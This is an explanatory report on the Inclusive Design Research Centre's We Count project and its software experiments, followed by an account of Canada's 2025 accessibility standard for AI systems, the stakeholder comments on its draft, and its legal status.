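A word cloud shows the words in a set of answers, with the most frequent ones largest. Treviranus asked the developers to reverse this so that minority or novel words would be large and central. She had already done the same with commercial software for a University of Toronto class.

In Fluid Project's *Inverted Wordles*, the developers objected that simply reversing the sizes would probably produce noisy and unstable results, because a word can occur once in a short text for any number of reasons. They proposed comparing how often each rare word appears in the text with how often it appears in ordinary language. Amazon had once done something similar with its "Statistically Improbable Phrases", which picked out wording characteristic of a particular book.

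Suppose "hoist" and "thing" each occur once in 200 words of answers, a rate of 5,000 per million. If ordinary English has 2 hoists and 400 things per million words, "hoist" is 2,500 times as common as usual in the answers and "thing" only 12.5 times. A cloud based on these ratios would enlarge "hoist", which is probably what the organiser wants. But a misspelling such as "hosit" hardly ever occurs in ordinary English, so its ratio would be even higher. The developers recognised that they would need accurate frequencies for rare words, but the readily available lists concentrated on common ones.

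The project built the simple version of the inverted word cloud, which Li describes in *Inverted Word Clouds*. People submit answers to a question, such as which three problems inclusive design should address first. The program checks for new answers every five seconds and highlights less frequent words by default. Users can switch to the usual display with a box marked "conventional weighting". Li mentions no comparison with ordinary language, but says that further development would depend on feedback.

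The noise objection is weaker for this tool than for a long text, because a word that occurs once in a survey may be one person's whole answer. A bigger problem is that people use different words for the same thing. If six people write "elevators", "lifts", "stairs", "ramps", "steps" and "access", the cloud shows six rare answers, although all six people may have the same complaint. The tool is therefore a poor way to measure opinion, but a good way to start a discussion if somebody can ask what each word meant.

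The code is still public. The Inclusive Design Institute, which Treviranus also directs, lists it among 78 repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub, though the listing doesn't show whether anyone uses it.

### Data that communities can trace and alter

The most ambitious software was the "pluralistic data infrastructure", a set of tools to help communities own data about themselves and combine it with data from elsewhere. Basman's *Pluralistic Data Infrastructure* describes its two main parts. The first records the *provenance* of every cell in a table, meaning where its data came from and what was done to it. The second is a system of open pipelines, which are series of steps that fetch, combine and transform data. One community can adapt another's pipeline without editing the original.

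Tracking the source of each cell matters because a merged table can mix good and bad information in a single row. A clinic's address may come from the government, its opening hours from a volunteer and its parking details from a guess. A single label for the whole table would hide these differences. Basman argues that any check for fairness depends on such records, since analysts need to know where data came from to account for its known biases.

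The pipelines solve a practical problem, which Basman, in *Openly authored data pipelines*, demonstrates with three authors:

- Author A fetches two spreadsheets of COVID-19 testing centres, one from We Count and one from the Ontario government, and joins them.
- Author B wants to add accessibility details after the join. B writes a short file that names A's pipeline as its parent and specifies the extra step.
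- Author C wants to save the joined table, together with a second file that gives its provenance.

Normally B would copy A's pipeline and edit the copy, which would miss any correction A made later. Basman's system instead merges the two files when it runs. It wraps A's join in a larger step that also contains B's addition and keeps the name "joined". C's instruction to save "joined" therefore works with either version, and C doesn't have to know that B exists. An authoring tool could show each person's view of the pipeline and how the two relate.

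Basman acknowledged that the demonstration ran on a mock-up within the Fluid Project's existing programming framework, and that the rewrite needed to support the idea properly had barely begun. The tools also dealt mainly with simple tables.

The design lets people trace a cell back to its source. Basman also says that community members can track every use of their data, which goes further than the demonstration. That would require everyone who receives a table to keep its provenance file, because a company that copies the table and discards the file breaks the trail. In machine learning, provenance can show that a person's record was in the training data, but not how much it affected a later decision. The infrastructure would therefore give a community better evidence in a dispute about an automated decision, but would not by itself explain the decision.

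### The COVID-19 map

The team used the infrastructure to build a public map of Ontario's COVID-19 testing centres. The IDRC called it a vaccination centre monitor, but the data are about testing. The province's feed gave each centre's location, hours and walk-in availability, with a single yes or no for accessibility. That isn't detailed enough for someone who can get through the door but not into the washroom. The map had separate entries for entrances, washrooms, parking, individual service and help with waiting, and showed the information as text as well as markers so that screen readers could read it.

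At first the developers meant to collect these accessibility details. Fluid Project's *Accessibility Map of COVID-19 Assessment Centres* describes the online resource they planned for people who needed a test. They hoped that the Ontario Digital Service would help them contact the centres. But the government's feed had no stable identifier for each centre, so when the list changed, the developers could not be sure which entry their additions belonged to.

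The finished map combined the feed with local and synthetic data, and users could click on a centre to see where its information came from. But the accessibility details were not real. We Count's *COVID-19 Vaccination Centre Data Monitor* states that a "random algorithm" generated them. The developers' instructions for checking the display describe a partial exception, a North York hospital that should appear with out-of-date information from 2020, while others should appear with synthetic information. The labels demonstrated provenance well because users could see which entries not to trust, but the map was no help to anyone choosing where to get a test.

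Rotenberg, Cooper and Downer documented that gap in *Accessibility of Canadian COVID-19 Testing Locations for People with Disabilities*, which examined the online information for 170 Ontario testing sites in March 2021. Only 14 sites listed at least three of five features, which included a wheelchair-accessible entrance, permission to bring a care partner and sign-language interpretation. About 10% listed interpreters. The researchers checked only websites, so some sites may have been more accessible than they appeared.

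They also found that 92.4% of the sites, or about 157, gave a telephone number. At fifteen minutes a call, one person would have needed 39 hours to ask them all about their washrooms and parking. Some would not have answered, and the details would have needed updating, but a week or two of telephoning would have produced a far more useful map. The pipeline could then have done the harder job it was designed for, keeping those answers attached to the government's list.

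The developers automated the updates with inclusive-design's *data-update-github*, a script that checks for a new version of the government's file and copies it to the project's repository. The Government of Ontario last updated its *COVID-19 assessment centre locations* (2020) on 27 September 2022, so the script has had no new version to copy since then.

There are few signs that others adopted the map's code. In September 2025, *covid-data-monitor*, a page about the package from the software security company Socket, showed one download a week and one maintainer. The download count would miss anyone who viewed the map on the project's website or copied the code from GitHub. The package's latest version was about a year old at that time, so somebody had updated it well after the grant ended.

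### The review of data science software

Disabled people can't do much data work if they can't use the software. A blind analyst may be able to write code with a screen reader but get nothing from a chart shown as an image with no description. One goal on the wiki page for Treviranus's project was to list data science tools and assess the accessibility of each.

Project Jupyter (2019), which makes widely used software for combining code, text and charts in one document, acknowledged in March 2019 that its main programs were not accessible. It set up a working group to fix them and meanwhile pointed users to add-ons that offered basic accessibility support.

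We Count's published findings are general. In *Introduction to Data Science Tools Resources in the We Count Research Library*, Lo writes that accessibility varies greatly between tools and is often an afterthought, so disabled data scientists rely on workarounds and trial and error. They may spend weeks learning a popular new tool before discovering they cannot use it. Lo directs readers to the library for advice on particular tools and for accounts from disabled people who work in the field.

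A list of tested tools would spare people much of that wasted effort, but the IDRC does not appear to have published one. The wiki's evaluation section names only one document, a plan for testing the Mac installer of Python, a common programming language. That plan does not show whether a blind analyst can use the software once it is installed. The library's advice is useful, but readers still have to work out which tool to choose.

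### Portable privacy preferences

Most online services present their terms as all or nothing, often in language that few people can follow. Joseph Scheuhammer, an IDRC developer, wanted people to be able to record once what data they were willing to share, in a form that any website or device could read. In an email to the W3C, Scheuhammer (2021) called it a "radical idea" that a person's preferences could serve as the privacy policy instead of the company's.

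The W3C launched a community group to develop the proposal on 14 June 2021. Four of its five initial supporters were working on We Count. The draft *Portable Personal Data Preferences Community Group Charter* proposed a common language in which people could state whom they trusted with their data, for what purpose, for how long and under what conditions. Services would use the same language to declare which data they needed, in a form that others could audit. For instance, someone might let a transit planner use their wheelchair's dimensions for one trip but not let an advertiser keep them.

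The declaration of essential data is the best part of the plan, because it would make a company justify each request for data. But the charter left privacy regulation out of its scope and gave companies no reason to accept a user's terms. A company that profits from personal data could refuse to serve anyone who withheld it, so users would again have to accept the company's terms in full or go without the service.

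The W3C had tried machine-readable privacy policies before, in a specification called P3P that was already obsolete. Scheuhammer first heard of it when another participant mentioned it in June 2021. The group could have learned from P3P why websites might ignore such a standard.

Fluid Project's *W3C Portable Personal Data Preferences Community Group* records a first meeting and a discussion of another team's requirements for data trusts, organisations that manage data on other people's behalf. It lists no specification for the preferences themselves. The IDRC's developers wrote code for a personal data server, and Inclusive Design Research Centre's *Initiatives* describes a way for people to save and retrieve their preferences while using a simple website. This covered storage, but companies still had no agreed standard for reading the preferences when the W3C closed the group on 7 April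 2023.

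## After the grant: from project to national standard, 2022–2026

### We Count after March 2022

The federal grant ended on 31 March 2022, but the Inclusive Design Research Centre (IDRC) kept the We Count name and website. The IDRC's *About* now describes We Count as the centre's site for all its work on inclusive AI, so the name no longer refers to a single fixed-term project. The newsletter was monthly in the spring of 2021 and now appears about every two months. The IDRC's *We Count Recount* acknowledges support from the centre itself, OCAD University and two outside organizations: the Hewlett Foundation and Accessibility Standards Canada, the federal standards body.

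Much of the later work dealt with rules. In January 2024 the IDRC held three sessions on how accessibility standards are developed. Participants played a cooperative board game about developing a standard, then changed the game to make the process more inclusive. The IDRC's *A Review of the Standards Development Process* lists roles including a policymaker, an industry expert and an expert with lived experience. The IDRC also reviewed Accessibility Standards Canada's policies for choosing and supporting committee members. In doing so it was advising one of its own funders, for which Treviranus chaired a committee.

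The Inclusive Design Research Centre reports that co-design research on digital regulation followed in March 2024, and that the Centre and Concordia University held an international accessibility conference in May.

### Who wrote the standard

A committee chaired by Treviranus was responsible for CAN-ASC-6.2:2025, Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems. The IDRC prepared the draft, according to its own *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems Standard*. Treviranus was already chair by April 2024, when Accessibility Standards Canada announced the speakers for a public meeting in its *Invitation to our Annual Public Meeting* (2024). The public could comment on the draft from 6 March to 5 May 2025, according to Mondaq's *Accessibility and artificial intelligence in the workplace*. OCAD University reported that the final version came out on 3 December 2025.

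Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) lists the committee's seventeen members and their employers. Treviranus and Lisa Liskovoi came from the IDRC, and Julia Stoyanovich had spoken in one of We Count's hiring webinars. Others worked for Adobe, Statistics Canada and the European Disability Forum. None worked for a bank, an airline or a telephone company, although federally regulated businesses like these are among the standard's intended users.

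The IDRC says We Count "helped shape" the standard. Accessibility Standards Canada attributes the content to the committee and doesn't mention an IDRC draft. The standard's bibliography includes the We Count website and the Future of Work and Disability report, but it also includes studies of acoustics and audiobooks, so a listing alone is weak evidence that a source influenced the standard.

The national standard's wording is better evidence, because it contains Treviranus's argument from the wheelchair test. The committee defines *statistical discrimination* as "the negative impact of statistical reasoning on individuals who are outliers", and adds that proportional representation in the data cannot fix it. (Economists usually use the term for judging a person by the average of their group.)

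The definition goes too far when it calls statistical reasoning "inaccurate or wrong" for everyone who is not average. The speech experiments showed that extra training can help even the people a system serves worst, and developers can collect much more data from a rare group than its share of the population would provide. The standard forbids under-representation of people with disabilities in training data but does not explicitly call for such oversampling.

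### Assessing harm to outliers

An organisation that follows the standard must assess a system's harms before deploying it and for as long as the system is in use. People with disabilities whom the system may affect must take part in the decisions. The organisation cannot consider only the majority's risks and benefits, and it must add up small harms. A failed identity check and a delayed benefit payment might each rank as low impact, but they do more damage when they happen to the same person in one month.

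Under the standard, an organisation may not delay protecting people from a serious or irreversible threat because it lacks "quantifiable certainty". This addresses the problem, from We Count's 2021 sessions on evidence, of a very small group that could not produce the statistics officials wanted. The wording closely follows the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, except that it calls for "effective" measures rather than "cost-effective" ones. The standard does not define how plausible a threat must be, so an organisation could still dismiss a personal account as not credible.

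An annex describes an invented facial recognition data set, collected in controlled laboratory settings from 100,000 people, over 90% of them without disabilities. The committee considers this unrepresentative data suitable for software that helps flight attendants check passport photos, provided a person can do the check instead without delay. It considers the same data unsuitable for controlling entry to a building with no human oversight and no other way in, where an error would leave somebody outside.

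### The right to a human decision

The committee did not expect better data to solve the problem, so under its standard, organisations may not subject people with disabilities to AI-assisted decisions without their informed consent and an equivalent alternative. A person can choose a decision made without AI, or one in which a human directly oversees the AI and verifies the result. An organisation that replaces human decisions with AI must keep staff who know enough about disability to decide such cases. It must also explain how to contest a decision, accept anonymous complaints and offer an appeal.

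This goes further than the disclosure, involvement and independent assessment that We Count's 2021 study group had asked for. The idea may have come from elsewhere, such as the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, also in the bibliography, which proposed human alternatives. But the standard gives the example of a blind person who may refuse exam software that tracks eye movements and ask for a human supervisor, which is close to a case in the study group's report.

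A right to refuse also avoids the main weakness of group fairness tests, because no auditor has to identify the people a tool handles badly. An applicant with a tremor can tell that a timed typing test will misjudge them and can ask for a human assessor without anyone calculating a pass rate, but only if the employer explains beforehand what the test measures.

The standard's clauses on alternatives don't entirely agree. One offers the choice to all clients, employees and other people affected, while another offers it only to people with disabilities. The first protects privacy better, because a request under the second would reveal a disability. The definition of an equivalent alternative also requires equal timeliness, but a later clause requires only "reasonable timeliness". An applicant might wait three weeks for a human decision, which could count as reasonable, and still lose the job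 because others got their decisions in a minute.

Under the standard, organisations must avoid some uses of AI, including emotion analysis and predictive policing of people with disabilities. This partly answers Bennett and Keyes's objection that a system can harm people even when it recognises them accurately. An employer who doesn't know which employees are disabled could be sure of complying only by not analysing any employee's emotions.

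### Participation and public records

People with disabilities must be able to take part in every stage of making and running an AI system. Anyone who makes tools for building AI must therefore ensure they meet EN 301 549, a European accessibility standard for digital products that Canada has adopted. This makes toolmakers responsible for the kind of barrier that We Count had described in data science software.

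Organisations must also seek disabled people's views when they design, buy or customise a system, and pay those who test it. Before a purchase, neutral experts must verify that the system meets the accessibility and equity criteria, a requirement close to the independent assessment the study group wanted. Recruiting disabled staff is only a recommendation.

The requirements for public information are extensive. An organisation must:

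- announce that it intends to use an AI system and notify national disability organisations
- disclose the training data and the factors that determine a decision
- name the people accountable for the system
- keep a public registry of harms, contested decisions, barriers and reports of inequitable treatment, including those that arise from low-impact decisions.

If a system stops meeting the accessibility or equity criteria, the organisation must stop using it until it has fixed the problem.

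People who consented to the use of their data can withdraw that consent at any time. We Count's work on portable privacy preferences had a similar aim. An organisation can easily delete a stored record, but removing the record's influence from a model already trained on it is much harder. The standard does not specify whether the organisation would have to retrain the model.

### Comments on the draft

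The most detailed public criticism came from the Canadian Association of the Deaf, in *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), its review of the draft. It welcomed the expanded definition of equity and the public registry but asked for stronger requirements, most of which are missing from the final text:

| Request in May 2025 | Final standard |
|---|---|
| Pay people with disabilities throughout the work, not only for testing | Requires paid involvement in design, testing and some impact assessments, but does not mention pay for governance |
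| Report results separately for different types of disability | Requires separate results for "people with disabilities" without specifying types |
| Set up a disability-led registry or organisation outside the regulated bodies | Each organisation keeps its own registry and later submits the information to a shared system, if one exists |
| Offer human interaction, including interpreters, when seeking consent | Requires informed consent, but mentions human interpreters only in notes on AI sign language, which are not binding |

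Reporting results separately for each type of disability would help larger groups, such as Deaf job applicants, but not the applicants in the earlier hiring example whose conditions were almost unique.

On the registry, the association warned that the standard could amount to self-regulation by more than 7,000 federally regulated bodies. Organisations that record their own failures have a reason to record few of them. The association also wanted people to be able to add their own cases to the registry for the benefit of others, even though an unusual accommodation can identify the person who needs it. The final standard allows an entry only if the person consents and the organisation can make it anonymous. Someone with a very rare disability may therefore be unable to publish their case even if they want to, so the registry will tend to leave out the outliers it should help.

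The association also asked for a share of revenue for Deaf people whose signing trains AI interpreters. The standard has no such provision.

### Cost and testability

No company or trade association appears to have published an estimate of the cost of compliance. The association's comments on cost were about who would bear it. It said that human rights law excuses employers from accommodations that cause "undue hardship", and that organisations often overlook the time and money needed to handle feedback in sign-language videos.

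The cost of human decisions would depend mostly on how many people asked for them. Suppose a bank makes 100,000 AI-assisted decisions a year and a human review takes half an hour. If customers ask for one in 2% of cases, the reviews take 1,000 hours a year, less than one full-time job. If they ask in 20% of cases, the reviews take 10,000 hours, or five to six jobs. Many requests might also mean that customers distrust the system, which the bank would have good reason to investigate.

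Testing compliance is harder because many of the obligations, whose breadth and specificity Baker Botts noted in *Canada Releases Accessibility Standard for Artificial Intelligence*, come without a measure. Under EN 301 549, ordinary text on a web page generally needs a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1, so two testers should get the same answer. The AI standard requires systems to "perform comparably" for people with disabilities and for others, and auditors might disagree about whether pass rates of 48% and 60% are comparable.

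The committee acknowledges in its introduction that precise, testable specifications best support compliance, but argues that the needs of people with disabilities vary too much, and AI changes too quickly, for them to work here. Accessibility Standards Canada nevertheless presents the standard as usable for conformity assessment. An assessor could already check whether a registry exists or whether testers were paid, but needs more guidance to judge whether outcomes are equitable. The committee promises that guidance in later parts of the standard, and the agency must begin a review by December 2029.

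### Legal force and adoption

The standard is voluntary, and Accessibility Standards Canada has no power to enforce it. The organization can recommend a standard to the minister responsible for the Accessible Canada Act, the federal accessibility law of 2019. The government can then require compliance by regulation.

The government has already done this with EN 301 549. It registered the *Regulations Amending the Accessible Canada Regulations* (Canada Gazette, 2025) two days after the AI standard came out. From December 2027, federal public bodies must make new and updated web pages conform to EN 301 549 as far as feasible. A year later, the duty extends to larger federally regulated companies, and to new mobile apps and downloadable documents.

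The regulations do not name the AI standard, but the two overlap because the AI standard relies on EN 301 549 for most of its requirements on accessible tools and outputs. A new chatbot on a federal department's website will generally have to work with a screen reader, but the regulations do not require its answers to be equally accurate for people with disabilities.

By late 2026, no organisation appears to have announced adopting the standard. Such an announcement could mean little, since organisations can use the standard in part or in full, as Lexpert reported in *Accessibility Standards Canada debuts accessible and equitable standard for AI systems*. The Standards Council of Canada's approval confirms that the standard met the Council's development requirements, not that it reduces harm.

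Employers may still find the standard useful for meeting laws that do bind them. Since January 2026, Ontario has required most employers with at least 25 employees to disclose in public job postings that they use AI to screen applicants. Writing for Canadian HR Reporter in 2026, Lorin MacDonald points out in *Does your hiring AI comply with accessibility law, not just privacy law?* that an employer can comply with this rule and still use a test that a blind applicant cannot complete. Employers already must accommodate disabled applicants, even when they buy their hiring software. MacDonald recommends the standard as a benchmark for choosing that software.

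Accessibility Standards Canada's draft *Accessible Cybersecurity* (2026), published in July, comes from a committee that Treviranus also chairs and that includes several of the same members.

### Treviranus's statements, 2025–2026

While the standard was in its final stages, Treviranus asked in the September–October 2025 issue of the Inclusive Design Research Centre's *Newsletter* what would happen if people pushed for "bolder transformational change" instead of the slow progress of recent decades. The standard is closer to that slow progress, because it is voluntary and organisations can adopt it in part.

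In the next issue Treviranus wrote that AI was causing "disproportionate harms" to people who were already struggling, but also acknowledged that it could help blind friends. Earlier in 2025 Treviranus had objected to the idea of a "best" approach to accessibility, because picking a winner also creates losers. The committee's reluctance to prescribe one technical solution fits that view.

By spring 2026 Treviranus hoped for "bottom-up systems, guided by people who need change and innovation", with or without AI, and not just systems that do the same things more efficiently. Treviranus had opened the 2020 talk with a similar complaint about machine learning. In the July–August 2026 issue, Treviranus called "cooperativism, mutual aid, and sharing" among disempowered people a formidable response to a sense of powerlessness. That August the IDRC hosted a webinar on community-led governance and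 its difficulties.

Cooperative ownership would go beyond the standard, under which an organisation must consult disabled people but still owns the system and makes the final decision. Members of a cooperative could decide what to build, what data to share and how to divide any income, which would meet the Canadian Association of the Deaf's request for a share of revenue. We Count's data infrastructure was an early attempt to provide tools for such a community. But a cooperative of 200 wheelchair users might have only one member who travels backwards. She would have a vote, but the other 199 could outvote her, and a model trained on the members' journeys would still have very few examples of journeys like hers.
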